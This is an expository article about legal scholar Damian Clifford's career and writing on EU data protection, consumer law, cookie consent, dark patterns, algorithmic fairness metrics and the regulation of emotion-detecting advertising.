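# Damian Clifford: career and scholarship on data protection, consumer law and emotional AI

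## Education and early articles on advertising, consent and fairness, to 2019

Damian Clifford is a legal scholar who works on data protection, privacy and the regulation of technology. He has been an Assistant Professor at the London School of Economics since September 2025. According to his LSE profile, he was previously a postdoctoral fellow at the Australian National University in 2020 and then a senior lecturer there until 2025. He received his doctorate from KU Leuven in Belgium in 2019, with a thesis on the legal limits to making money from people's emotions online.

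Most of what is on record about his training comes from the acknowledgements of that thesis, *The Legal Limits to the Monetisation of Online Emotions* (2019). In 2009–10 he was on the moot court team at Université Jean-Moulin Lyon 3. He later took an LLM in intellectual property and e-law at University College Cork, and he credits two teachers there, Maeve McDonagh and Darius Whelan, with the encouragement that took him to Belgium. On 1 July 2014 he started at Leuven's Interdisciplinary Centre for Law & ICT, which later became the Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP). He held a Research Foundation Flanders fellowship from October 2015 to October 2019.

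### The law behind one advertisement

A visitor to a news website might read three articles about running. An ad network, a company that places advertisements on many sites, stores on her computer a small file containing a number, called a cookie. When she opens another site, the network reads the number, adds the visit to her profile and shows her an advertisement for running shoes, without anyone learning her name.

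EU data protection law still applies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs the processing of personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person, the "data subject". A number that singles out one visitor is enough to make that visitor identifiable. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Here the controllers are the ad network and, for its part in sending the visitor's data to the network, the news site.

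Under the GDPR, a controller needs a legal ground to process personal data. It can obtain the person's consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, or show that the processing is necessary for a contract with the person. It can also rely on legitimate interests without asking the person, but must then weigh its own or a third party's interests against theirs. Cookies also fall under the ePrivacy Directive, which, with narrow exceptions, requires consent for storing or reading information on someone's device, whether or not the information is personal data. An advertising network therefore needs consent for the cookie even if it thinks its commercial interest would justify profiling the person. Even with a valid legal ground, the GDPR's fairness principle requires processing to be fair as well as lawful and transparent.

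Consumer law governs the advertisement itself. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (the UCP Directive) bans unfair practices by businesses towards consumers. The blacklist in its Annex I contains practices that are always unfair, such as paid promotion disguised as editorial content. For most other practices, the test is whether they would mislead or pressure the average consumer, a reasonably informed and careful person, into a decision she would not otherwise have made. One advertisement for shoes therefore falls under two bodies of law with different tests, and much of Clifford's writing before 2019 concerns how well they fit together.

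### Cookies and the limits of consent

The earliest article on Clifford's publication list, *EU Data Protection Law and Targeted Advertising* (2014), reworked his Cork LLM thesis, which McDonagh had supervised. The GDPR was then a draft, and a 1995 directive was still the law. Lawyers disputed whether tracking involved personal data at all. In 2010 the Irish High Court had held that IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, were not personal data; in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that they were. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the national data protection authorities, thought that a tracking cookie counted as personal data even without an IP address. Clifford thought this reading the most probable.

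A 2009 amendment to the ePrivacy Directive required sites to obtain consent before placing a cookie, where previously they had only needed to offer a chance to opt out. Some national authorities suggested that leaving a browser on its default settings counted as consent. Clifford followed the Working Party in doubting this. Most people did not know that anyone was tracking them, let alone which setting would stop it, so their failure to change the settings was hard to read as agreement.

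Clifford was nearly as sceptical of the Commission's proposed remedy. The draft GDPR would have made all consent explicit, and he expected this to lead to more prompts and less attention to each. He also drew on the American scholar Lauren Willis's idea of "sticky defaults", meaning that more people keep a default setting than would pick it if they had to choose. Whoever sets the default therefore largely determines the outcome, which explains why advertisers fought so hard over it.

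In the second half of the article, Clifford looked for a better approach. Industry codes offered only an opt-out and could not compel their members. Advertisers were free to ignore Do Not Track, a browser signal that a user did not want to be tracked. Clifford thought that treating personal data as property people could sell would produce more standard contracts that nobody negotiates, and it was hard to reconcile with the European view of privacy as part of the person. He preferred a design by Ian Brown in which the profile never leaves the user's device. The advertiser sends several advertisements, the device picks the one that fits, and no data go back. Clifford wanted the law to require products to be built with protections of this kind, an approach known as privacy by design. He concluded that the Commission had "wrongly focused on the issue of consent".

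Clifford was right about consent fatigue, as anyone who regularly clicks through cookie banners can confirm. The remedy has been less successful, because the GDPR requires controllers to practise data protection by design but only encourages the makers of devices and software to do so. In the running-shoe case, the duty falls on the ad network, which has the least reason to give up the profile. Clifford had predicted that manufacturers and ad networks would resist.

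### Advertising that does not look like advertising

The cookie article barely discusses how advertisements affect the people who see them, a question Clifford took up in a paper on children. *Toying with children's emotions, the new game in town?* (Verdoodt, Clifford and Lievens, 2016) asks whether EU law allows advergames, which are online games that companies commission to promote their brands. (Valerie Verdoodt was a colleague at Leuven. According to Clifford's thesis, this was his first paper with "emotions" in the title.) A child who plays an advergame takes part in the advertising instead of watching it. She often cannot tell the sales message from the game, and she comes to associate the fun with the brand. Data make the technique more powerful, because a company that records children's behaviour can work out where they depart from rational choice and fit its marketing to those weak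 points.

There is decent evidence for the first half of that argument. The European Commission's *The impact of online marketing on children's behaviour* (2018) drew on a close study of 25 of the most popular online games and a survey of parents in eight countries, and concluded that children do not always understand the marketing they see. The second half was more of a warning, since the 2016 paper describes what profiling "potentially" allows. The paper's contribution was to treat the manipulation of emotion as a legal problem before there were many examples of it in practice.

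In *Integrative advertising*, Clifford and Verdoodt (2017) examined which laws apply to the wider range of techniques that mix commercial with non-commercial content, and found the rules inconsistent. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive has the most detailed requirements for advertising, but one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) excludes online games, so it probably doesn't cover advergames. A newspaper's website can fall under that directive for its video section and under looser rules for its articles, even when both carry the same promotion. The UCP Directive is much broader, but it applies to practices "directly connected with" promoting or selling a product. A game that only makes a child fond of a brand is a borderline case.

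Each regime requires the advertiser to make advertising recognisable, on the theory that a person who recognises a sales pitch will discount it. Clifford and Verdoodt conclude that recognition alone is not enough, and that consumers, especially children, need education if the average consumer is to remain a sensible standard. This conclusion is rather mild given the argument that precedes it. The UCP Directive lets courts judge a practice by the average member of a vulnerable group, which helps protect children. It does much less for an adult whom a company has profiled well enough to know her moods, and education would not obviously protect her either. By February 2018 Clifford had turned to this problem, giving a seminar at the Information Law and Policy Centre (2018) in London on the commercial use of emotion detection and on consumer laws that presuppose a rational decision-maker.

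### Two kinds of fairness

Even if consent and labels are weak, the GDPR still has the fairness principle, which lawyers often cite but seldom define. Clifford and Jef Ausloos try to define it in *Data Protection and the Role of Fairness* (2018). They argue that fairness is distinct from the other data protection principles and runs through the whole Regulation, and they divide it into procedural fairness and fair balancing.

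Procedural fairness requires a controller to tell people in plain terms what it does with their data, answer their requests without undue delay, and take some care that they understand and can use their rights. Fair balancing requires the controller to give real weight to data subjects' rights and interests and not to "ride roughshod" over their wishes, a phrase from the legal scholar Lee Bygrave that Clifford later quoted.

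Both apply before processing begins (*ex ante*) and while it is going on (*ex post*). Before the ad network profiles the runner, it has to choose a legal ground, and each ground involves some balancing. Under legitimate interests, the network must weigh its revenue against her interest in not having a stranger follow her from site to site. Under consent, the balancing comes from the requirement that consent be "freely given", because a site that turns away everyone who refuses may not have offered a free choice. Once the profile exists, she can ask to see it, have it corrected or erased, or object to it.

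The second weighing matters because the network does the first in advance, when it knows nothing about the particular visitor and can only consider visitors as a class. If she objects under the GDPR, the controller must consider her own situation and show compelling grounds to continue. For direct marketing, the legislature has already done the weighing, so profiling for that purpose must stop if she objects.

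It is a useful overview, and other scholars have used it; Scopus, a citation database, counts 97 citations of Clifford and Ausloos. The trouble is that the GDPR leaves controllers to work out in the first instance how they will comply, so the company that profits from the processing is also the first to decide whether it is fair. A teaching case in the tutorial *What does 'fairness' mean in (data protection) law?* illustrates the problem. The maker of a smart fridge wants to share data on owners' eating habits with a health insurer, which would charge more to people with fatty diets and less to those who buy premium organic food. Poorer households would probably pay more. A manufacturer weighing its own interests against those of "the user" could easily overlook this effect, either by accident or because it is convenient to do so.

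Clifford and Ausloos acknowledged gaps and called for more work to define the fairness principle. A later paper, *Substantive fairness in the GDPR*, goes further, arguing that a company can follow every procedural rule in the Regulation and still treat people unfairly, and that the GDPR gives no guidance on what a fair outcome would be. It proposes drawing that guidance from consumer, competition, non-discrimination and data protection law.

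### Joining up with consumer and competition law

By then Clifford had begun studying two of those neighbouring fields with Inge Graef, a competition and data lawyer at Tilburg, and Peggy Valcke, his supervisor at Leuven. Helberger, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Reyna (2017), who thank Clifford for his comments, had described the usual division of labour, in which consumer law deals with fair contracting and data protection law with fair processing. In *Fairness and enforcement*, Graef, Clifford and Valcke (2018) added competition law and argued that, because a notion of fairness underlies all three regimes, it can be used to align their protections and the work of their authorities.

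In the running-shoe case, a data protection authority would look at the profile, a consumer authority would look at the advertisement, and a competition authority might ask whether the visitor had any comparable site to go to instead, so each would see only part of the problem. In the Information Law and Policy Centre's *ILPC Spotlight Interview Dr Damian Clifford* (2019), Clifford asked where the law should locate the harm when a consumer problem begins with an earlier misuse of data. He wanted the authorities to agree on how their roles overlap. He praised the Digital Clearinghouse, a network in which regulators from the three fields exchange views, and the German Federal Cartel Office's February 2019 decision against Facebook.

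In that decision, a competition authority put the idea into practice by using data protection law. As *Consumer Protection* (2021) recounts, the office found that network effects left people little choice but to accept Facebook's terms, including the collection of data about them from third-party sources, so their consent was not voluntary under the GDPR. The article *Kaleidoscopic data-related enforcement in the digital age* warns that several authorities may now pursue the same practice independently, or borrow each other's concepts for their own ends, and that the result can be incoherent. It proposes a binding coordination mechanism at EU level. The three fields' shared use of the term "fairness" does not provide that coordination, and the term's meaning differs slightly between them.

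*Pre-formulated Declarations of Data Subject Consent* (2019), by Clifford, Graef and Valcke, is the last of the early articles and covers the differences in detail. It starts from Recital 42 of the GDPR, which provides that consent declarations written in advance by the controller, as nearly all are online, should not contain unfair terms within the meaning of the EU's 1993 Unfair Terms Directive. It therefore seems that a consent form has to pass a test from contract law.

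Part of that test transfers easily. The 1993 directive requires plain, intelligible language, and the Court of Justice held in *Kásler* (2014) that a term must be not only grammatically clear but also clear enough for the consumer to work out its economic consequences. The GDPR requires similar clarity, and in some respects more. The match is still imperfect, because contract law resolves an ambiguous term in the consumer's favour, whereas under the GDPR an ambiguous explanation of what happens to someone's data is itself a breach.

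The rest of the test, whether a term creates a significant imbalance contrary to good faith, is harder to apply to consent. Consent and contract are separate grounds under the GDPR, and using contract law to police consent blurs them. The 1993 directive also largely exempts "core terms", the main subject of the contract and its price, from review for fairness as long as they are clear. Treating a visitor's data as the price of a free service would recognise the data's economic value, but it might put the most important part of the deal beyond review. Data protection and consumer protection also differ in constitutional status, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the first a right and the second only a principle, which carries less weight. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the two fairness tests run in parallel and stay distinct, whereas the scholar Dan Svantesson sees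 the GDPR as specialised guidance on how the contract test applies to data.

The article uses competition law to help assess whether consent is "freely given". It argues that data protection and consumer law safeguard a person's ability to choose, while competition law can ensure that there are options to choose between. A company's market dominance could therefore indicate the kind of imbalance that makes consent suspect. The Court of Justice came close to this view in July 2023, when it ruled in the German Facebook case that dominance does not by itself invalidate consent but is an important factor in deciding whether users gave it freely. This helps against Facebook but does little for visitors to an ordinary news site, which is not dominant and may show them the same take-it-or-leave-it banner as all its rivals.

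## The doctoral thesis on making money from online emotions, 2019

Clifford's early articles are mostly about people who agree to tracking without knowing much about it. In his doctoral thesis, he considers what changes when the company tracking them can also tell what mood they are in. Peggy Valcke and Eleni Kosta supervised the thesis, and he defended it at Leuven on 3 July 2019. In an interview with the Information Law and Policy Centre that year, he recalled a rehearsal talk at the Australian National University that ran for almost an hour and "barely scratched the surface". He had focused on how data protection and consumer policy fit together, and found that the audience missed his main conclusions. He simplified the talk for his defence, where he had 20 minutes. In the thesis itself, the central proposal only appears after page 300.

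Clifford asks whether EU law on advertising, consumer protection, data protection and privacy does enough to offset the power that businesses have over consumers when they make money from emotions online. The technology is emotional AI, meaning systems that detect, classify and respond to people's emotional states. Clifford considers only businesses' dealings with consumers, which excludes political micro-targeting and fake news. He also sets aside emotion detection sold as a feature, such as home lighting that adjusts to the owner's mood. He is interested instead in companies using such mood data for advertising, which takes very little extra technology once they hold the data.

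### Emotion in a law built on reason

Advertisers have always sold through emotion. The labelling and information duties in EU law, however, rest on the assumption that an informed person will decide by reason, which Clifford calls the rationality paradigm. Under this paradigm, emotion interferes with decisions, whereas psychologists and neuroscientists now regard it as integral to making them. This mismatch was tolerable while advertisers were guessing at the feelings of a mass audience. Clifford's premise is that it becomes a much greater problem once everyday devices can detect an individual's emotions in real time.

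One response would be to drop the paradigm. The legal scholar David Arkush argues that lawmakers should stop opposing reason to emotion and instead study which influences on people to promote and which to mute. Clifford does not go that far. He argues that if the law no longer presumed that people can choose for themselves, the state would have to choose for them, and legislators have emotions too. He borrows the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's description of the rational legal subject as a "functional fiction", which no real person matches but a liberal legal system cannot work without. Regulation should then keep the fiction functional. For this he relies on Joseph Raz, who held that autonomy requires adequate mental abilities, a decent range of options and independence from manipulation, and that the state may have to secure those conditions. On this view, a ban on certain sales techniques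 can protect people's freedom to choose.

Clifford probably overstates his disagreement with Arkush. Abandoning the rational consumer as a legal standard would not oblige the state to make everyone's decisions, and Clifford ultimately agrees with Arkush that advertising law needs rethinking. Their disagreement matters more for legal theory than for how either would treat a manipulative advertisement.

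Clifford is careful not to overstate the danger. He notes that emotion detection is inexact, that reading emotions from faces has severe critics, and that knowing someone is sad is of limited use without knowing why. Even perfect detection would not make consumers "entirely malleable". He is concerned about scale, because a technique that raises a targeted group's response by some percentage could have a real effect across a whole society without working on everyone. He concedes that the impact on economic decisions is unknown, so he bases his argument on a plausible risk rather than measured harm.

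### A billboard that reads faces

The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Emotion detection personalisation and autonomous decision making online* (2018), a page about Clifford's London seminar that February, reproduces discussant Edina Harbinja's question about whether data about emotions are personal data, or even sensitive data. Clifford thinks the GDPR plainly applies in most settings. A smartwatch that tracks its owner's mood collects information about an identifiable person, and a company that wants to use that information for advertising will normally need the owner's consent. It is harder to decide whether the GDPR applies to a screen in the street.

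In 2015 the advertising agency M&C Saatchi tested a poster for places such as bus stops. A camera detected the facial expressions of up to 12 people at a time, and software gradually changed the poster's content towards whatever got the best reaction. The companies involved said the system stored no data. Screens above Piccadilly Circus in London later used similar technology to estimate the age, sex and mood of people in the crowd, and to detect whether they had glasses or a beard.

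As with a cookie, whether anyone in the crowd is identifiable depends on whether the system singles people out. The Saatchi test seems not to have done so, because the poster adapted to passers-by as a group and no data was kept, so nobody could later connect a face with a person. Clifford cites an opinion of the Article 29 Working Party that supports this reading. The Working Party considered that a set of facial features that can only sort people into categories, such as male or female, is generally not personal data, provided that nobody links it to an individual's record, profile or original image.

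There are also arguments that the GDPR does apply. Capturing a face may count as processing even if it lasts an instant, and a screen that changed its advertisement for a particular woman would be singling her out. Information can also "relate to" a person through its effect on her, so the better the advertisement works, the stronger the case that the GDPR applies. Clifford leaves the point open, but his reading of the definition leads to the strange result that the GDPR would cover a billboard only if its advertising worked. The GDPR's stricter rules on biometric data don't settle the matter, because they cover only personal data.

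If the GDPR does apply, people do not consent or enter into a contract by walking past an advertising panel, which leaves legitimate interests as the operator's legal basis. The operator itself weighs its interests against those of the people walking past, and the precautions it took to stay outside the GDPR now count in its favour. Clifford therefore asks whether it makes any difference to the operator if the GDPR applies.

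It does, because of the right to object. When someone objects to direct marketing, the company must stop, without any further weighing of interests. Clifford thinks this gives companies a good reason to design their systems so that the GDPR does not apply. He also mentions, without pursuing the point, that the right is difficult to use against a public screen. If the screen keeps no record of individuals, its operator cannot tell who has objected. To respect objections, the operator would have to start recognising faces, which would be worse for everyone's privacy.

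The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy separately from data protection, so the right to privacy might cover a screen that processes no personal data. In *Rotaru v Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that public information can fall within private life when someone systematically collects and stores it, but these screens store nothing. Clifford finds *X v Iceland* (1976) more promising because private life there included forming relationships with others, "especially in the emotional field", to develop one's personality. If people began to guard their expressions near the screens or avoid the square, that could amount to an interference, but showing it would require evidence of how people behave, which legal analysis can't provide.

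He then argues that the gap is narrower than it first appears, because a screen powerful enough to change how people behave would probably also process information that relates to them, and the GDPR would then apply. It would still not cover a slight effect on each person in a crowd. Some scholars have proposed a right of "group privacy" to deal with this, though they expect it to have difficulty gaining legal recognition. Clifford prefers ordinary legislation that protects people collectively, so he turns to consumer law.

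### Consent first, manipulation later

Consumer law already prohibits aggressive practices under the UCP Directive, including "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. One factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair her judgement. A shop that detects distress and times its offers accordingly might well fall within this rule.

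Clifford argues that if a consumer validly consented to emotional personalisation, it is hard to call the result unfair, because she chose it. If her consent was invalid, the company broke data protection law before she saw any offer. A company that relies on legitimate interests has almost certainly broken it too if its advertising distorts people's choices, because it has misjudged the balance between its interests and theirs. Clifford concludes that a remedy works best before any processing begins.

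This relies more on consent than his own work justifies. Someone can knowingly agree to mood-based recommendations in January and still be exploited on a bad night in June. Clifford partly concedes this when he questions whether consent can legitimise every later form of personalisation. A better, practical argument for acting early is that information and a right to complain come too late to help much once a person has bought something in a vulnerable state.

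### Banning the purpose

The proposal begins with the GDPR's rule that personal data may only be collected for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", which is separate from the requirement to have a legal ground such as consent. A company that collects data to commit fraud has an unlawful purpose, so it cannot make the collection lawful by obtaining consent or by arguing that its interests outweigh those of its victims. Clifford infers that other branches of law can decide which purposes are legitimate, and that consumer law is well placed to do so for dealings between businesses and consumers.

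He would use the UCP Directive's blacklist. If the EU legislature added certain uses of emotion detection to it, those uses would be unlawful under consumer law. They would therefore be illegitimate purposes under the GDPR, regardless of whether consent was valid or how the interests balanced.

Banning processing according to its purpose has a technical advantage. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a member state may not prescribe in advance, for whole categories of data, the result of weighing the interests involved. A national law stating that legitimate interests can never justify processing data about emotions would conflict with that ruling. Clifford's ban would not change how interests are weighed, because it would apply before that step.

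Germany's telecoms regulator had already set a rough precedent by banning an internet-connected doll called Cayla, and later children's smartwatches that let parents listen in, under a national law against secret recording. The toys stayed on sale in several other member states. Clifford points out that the regulator had banned products rather than the underlying practice, so it could only react to each new toy as it appeared.

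He would forbid Facebook from targeting vulnerable teenagers. He would also forbid companies from using "super cookies" designed to last permanently for commercial purposes aimed at consumers, and from manipulating choices through "dark patterns", interface designs that trick people into doing things they might not want to do. He supports the ban on targeting teenagers with a good analogy to EU audiovisual law, which forbids advertising prescription medicines to the public. He argues that it would therefore be odd to let a company target the emotional state that reveals the illness.

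Of the three items on the list, only the targeting of teenagers clearly involves detecting emotions. The other two are general problems of online business. A few pages earlier, Clifford discusses a cookie similar to the super cookie that reappears after the user deletes it. He says the benefit of blacklisting it would be "disputable" because existing law already makes it unfair. A better list would have started with the cases that the billboard example shows to be uncertain.

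Clifford is more forceful about personalised prices. A reform of EU consumer law, then close to adoption, would require traders to tell consumers when an automated system had personalised a price. Clifford objects that a duty to disclose the practice also legitimises it. He accepts student discounts and cheaper bulk purchases, and agrees that some price differences benefit consumers, but he objects to prices based on opaque categories that a machine has inferred from someone's profile. He argues that at least some of these belonged on the blacklist. A notice that a price is personalised does not explain how the trader set it, and Clifford thinks the legal certainty created by the disclosure duty favours industry over consumers.

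### What stands in the way

The blacklist is not absolute in practice, because courts still have to decide whether a blacklisted practice has taken place. In doing so, they have considered the circumstances and how the average consumer would understand them. That standard protects people less than the GDPR does. Clifford acknowledges that a court could find no blacklisted practice even where a company had plainly breached the GDPR. Very specific prohibitions would address this, but he says they have proved difficult to draft. They are also in tension with his aims, since companies could easily avoid a narrow ban on a current technique by adopting a new one.

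A second obstacle is that the UCP Directive fully harmonises the law in its field, so member states may not give consumers more protection there than it provides. Only the EU legislature can add to the blacklist. A national government that tried out a ban on emotional targeting under consumer law would probably breach EU law. The proposal therefore depends on agreement among the EU institutions, which Clifford criticises for putting the internal market ahead of consumers.

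The least resolved part of Clifford's argument is whether the EU has the power to enact his proposed ban. The treaties give the EU a specific basis for legislating on data protection, but its consumer law rests largely on the need to make the internal market work. Clifford's ban would use consumer law to protect autonomy and other fundamental rights. He takes seriously a warning from Elise Muir, a member of his jury, that such indirect legislation can set a standard for fundamental rights without a full political debate about them. He points to a treaty provision that allows the EU to support its member states' consumer policies, but they would remain free to adopt stricter rules, so it would not produce a uniform ban.

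The largest difficulty is deciding what to ban. All advertising tries to persuade, and Clifford needs a line between persuasion and manipulation. His working definition of manipulation is disabling people's capacity to choose even when they are trying to make what they consider the correct decision. To make this more usable, he borrows a scheme from the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who distinguished three degrees of "nudge", a technique for steering behaviour without forbidding any option:

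- A first-degree nudge helps people think, for example by giving them clear information.
- A second-degree nudge uses a known weakness, such as the tendency to stick with a default, to push a decision in a chosen direction.
- A third-degree nudge shapes what people want in a way that blocks reflection altogether.

Baldwin was writing about governments, and Clifford suggests that the scheme could also help to judge companies. The third degree is the obvious place for a ban, but Clifford concedes that exploiting a weakness and blocking reflection may differ more in strength than in method. An advertisement for comfort food uses the same technique whether the person seeing it is a little low or in despair. A regulator would have to know how strongly it worked on each person, which, according to the thesis, nobody can yet measure. Clifford leaves the question of where to draw the line to future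 work with philosophers and social scientists.

Clifford concludes that neither data protection law nor consumer law can deal with emotion monetisation alone, that bringing them together raises the question of what the separate right to data protection is for, and that the EU's legal order shapes any future regulation, including how much protection member states can offer. These conclusions are more cautious than his proposal, which he presents as a possibility to explore in more detail. The proposal's lasting merit is that it showed how a prohibition in one branch of law could rule out a purpose in another, five years before the EU adopted an AI Act that prohibits some uses of AI outright.

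### Ethics, law and new rights

The thesis appeared when companies and governments were publishing many sets of ethical principles for AI. Clifford uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between "hard" ethics, the values that shape the law, and "soft" ethics, which concerns what people should do beyond what the law requires. He thinks soft ethics can help interpret the GDPR's fairness principle in a particular case, but he is much less willing to let it replace legislation. He notes that the European Commission's expert group on AI drew criticism in 2019 for failing to name any uses of AI that should be off limits.

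He was blunter in the interview with the Information Law and Policy Centre. He said debates on AI kept returning to ethics without getting beyond the balance of good and bad predictions, and that "ethics washing" had become prevalent. He valued ethical analysis but did not accept it as a substitute for regulation. "I'm a lawyer not an ethicist", he said, adding that some aspects of the technology needed precise rules. He wanted legal research to deal with specific applications and thought everything ultimately depended on robust enforcement. The criticism is fair, though it also applies to his thesis, which calls for precise prohibitions but leaves most of them for others to write.

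Another popular answer was to create new human rights. Christoph Bublitz had argued for a right to "cognitive liberty", and the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research body, for a right not to be measured, analysed or coached. Clifford urges caution because freedom of thought and privacy are already fundamental rights. He worries that adding new ones will dilute the idea of a fundamental right before anyone has worked out what the existing ones cover.

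Valcke, Clifford and Dessers return to the question in *Constitutional Challenges in the Emotional AI Era*, a 2021 book chapter that grew out of a keynote by Valcke and, by its own account, "draws heavily" on the thesis. (Viltė Kristina Dessers also appears in publication lists as Viltė Kristina Steponėnaitė.) They present proposals for new rights as a basis for further research and do not judge whether the proposals are appropriate. They doubt that existing law can settle where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, because some practices fall outside its scope and others operate on a scale that individual rights cannot match. Their example of a practice outside the law's scope is the Piccadilly screens. According to an archived privacy policy they cite, the screens had stopped collecting data in September 2018, before Clifford finished the thesis.

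## Research and teaching at the Australian National University, 2020–2025

Clifford first went to Australia as a visitor. When the Information Law and Policy Centre interviewed him in 2019, shortly after his defence, he was an honorary fellow at Melbourne Law School. He credited luck for the invitation that had led to his rehearsal talk at the Australian National University (ANU). Megan Richardson, a privacy scholar at Melbourne, became his most frequent co-author over the following years.

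He told the Centre that he had studied only EU law for years and wanted to see how its approach fitted into the wider world. Australia made a useful comparison because it has no constitutional right to data protection and tends to treat privacy as a matter for the market. Its competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), had also just published a report on digital platforms.

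Clifford joined the ANU in Canberra as a postdoctoral fellow in 2020 and became a senior lecturer in 2021. Some of his work there was part of Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI), a project on how to design data and AI systems that are democratically and legally legitimate. A call for doctoral students by ANU (2020) dates the project to 2019, though a talk notice, UT Austin's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), gives 2018. In 2020 it had ten chief investigators and nine research fellows, drawn from philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology and law. As part of one of its themes, personalisation, the team asked whether consumer law was "up to the task" of dealing with online behavioural advertising, much the same question Clifford had just spent four years on.

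HKU's notice for his Hong Kong talk, *Data Protection and (In)accuracy* (2023), lists him as a chief investigator of HMI. He may have begun as one of its nine fellows, but his LSE profile lists the 2020 fellowship without naming a project. HMI was supporting his research by May 2021.

He was also an investigator on a project about socially responsible insurance, led by the ANU philosopher Seth Lazar. Dela Cruz (2022) reported in *ADM+S researchers awarded ARC Linkage Grant* that the team wanted to find out how society would gain or lose when insurers use AI to design products, set prices and handle claims. Insurance spreads losses across many people, and an insurer that can predict each customer's losses has less reason to spread them. The grant record, the Australian Research Council's *Socially Responsible Insurance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists an award of A$496,042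 for February 2023 to February 2026. According to MINT, a research lab at the ANU, Insurance Australia Group was to add A$350,000 and the university A$100,000. The country's largest general insurer was therefore paying for more than a third of a study of its own industry, and one of its staff sat on the team. That arrangement probably gave the researchers a better view of how insurers set prices but made them less independent.

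### Fairness as a number

Clifford's 2018 article with Jef Ausloos left the GDPR's fairness principle still needing a firmer definition. Computer scientists had produced more than twenty definitions of a fair algorithm, each precise enough to calculate. In *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments* (2021), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who works on the philosophy of AI, and Clifford asked whether the law could use these definitions. They tested the idea on the data protection impact assessment, which a controller must carry out before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights.

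Fairness should matter in that exercise when deciding what counts as a high risk, how to treat automated decisions, and whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. Kasirzadeh and Clifford found almost nothing about it in the regulators' guidance. The main EU guidelines and the general guidance from the French and Irish authorities did not refer to the fairness principle, and the British regulator mentioned fairness only in passing.

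They then went through the main metrics:

- **Blindness** hides a sensitive attribute, such as race, from the algorithm. It fails when a postcode or an income gives the attribute away.
- **Statistical parity** requires the same rate of favourable predictions for each group, which can mislead when the groups differ in whatever the algorithm is predicting.
- **Equality of opportunity** requires that people who qualify for something have the same chance of getting it, whichever group they belong to. It does nothing to close an existing gap between groups.
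- **Individual fairness** requires similar treatment for similar people, so someone has to decide how to measure similarity.
- **Counterfactual fairness** requires the same prediction for a person if her race or gender had been different. It is hard to say what else about her life would then have stayed the same.

A controller cannot adopt all of the metrics, because some are mathematically incompatible except in trivial cases. Suppose a court uses a tool to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. In group A, 50 of 100 people would reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. The tool flags 50 people in group A, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags would reoffend, and it flags 80% of those who would. But among people who would not reoffend, it flags 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and only 4 of 80 in group B (5%).

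Better programming would not remove this conflict. If *p* is the share of a group who would reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who would, and *s* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, then the false-alarm rate is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

When *v* and *s* are the same for both groups and the tool makes some mistakes, the false-alarm rates can match only if *p* matches too.

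The article's best point is that if fairness under the GDPR meant satisfying a fairness metric, a company could choose whichever metric its system did well on. The metrics are also too narrow. They mostly measure bias between groups, but under the GDPR, processing is also unfair when it is misleading or unexpected. For example, an advertiser that exploited the low moods of men and women equally could get a perfect score.

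Kasirzadeh and Clifford still think metrics are useful as part of an assessment. They suggest that a thorough assessment will often be a large part of acting fairly, but this is hard to reconcile with their observation that a company's whole business model may be unfair. The GDPR also does not require companies to publish their assessments, so outsiders would rarely learn which metric a company had chosen or why. Kasirzadeh and Clifford are more convincing on legislation, where they argue for an open debate about which kinds of processing the law should treat as unfair in themselves. They cite the EU's draft AI Act, then a few weeks old, as a move in that direction. Clifford had made a similar argument about emotional advertising in his thesis.

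### Four ways to ask for consent

Clifford had written about cookie consent since 2014, focusing mostly on what the law required. *Dark Patterns and the Legal Requirements of Consent Banners* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2020) examined the banners that websites displayed. Clifford wrote it with fellow data protection lawyer Cristiana Santos, design researcher Colin Gray, and computer scientists Nataliia Bielova and Michael Toth.

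They drew on 560 popular websites whose banners used the advertising industry's standard consent framework, and reviewed screen recordings from more than 50 of them. They then examined selected designs from the perspectives of the designer, the interface, the user and society, a method called interaction criticism. This method cannot show how common a design is or how many people it influences, so they cited experiments by others for evidence of influence. In one, with 40 participants, removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 percentage points.

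The first design was the consent wall, which blocks a site until the visitor accepts or refuses tracking. Bloomberg's European site had one in March 2020. The GDPR partly supports this design, because it requires a request for consent to stand apart from other matters. But the request must also not disrupt the service unnecessarily, and the team concluded that whether a consent wall does so depends on context.

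A tracking wall also blocks the site, but only lets the visitor accept tracking. Yahoo's had an "I agree" button and a link to more information, but no way to refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, had rejected such walls in May 2020. The team therefore thought regulators could act against them at once, though the British and Austrian authorities had disagreed with most of their counterparts.

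Some sites instead offered a reduced service to visitors who refused tracking. Medical News Today, for example, sent them to another site with only ten pages. Gray and colleagues thought this might be acceptable if visitors knew the consequence before choosing, but expected that most examples would not meet this condition. A paid version without tracking would give people another option, but it would make privacy easier for the rich to obtain.

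The last group consisted of familiar layout tricks, such as a bright "accept" button next to a grey "reject" button or a settings link that looks like ordinary text. The legal principle that refusing should be as easy as accepting is fairly clear, but it is harder to apply because colour, size, position and wording work in combination. The team doubted that anyone could list all the misleading designs in advance, and was not sure that a fully neutral design exists.

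This is a problem for a law that depends on consent banners. Gray and colleagues considered standardising the banners, which would make violations easier to detect automatically, and asked whether a legal ground other than consent could reduce the burden on users. Using another ground for tracking cookies would require amending the ePrivacy Directive.

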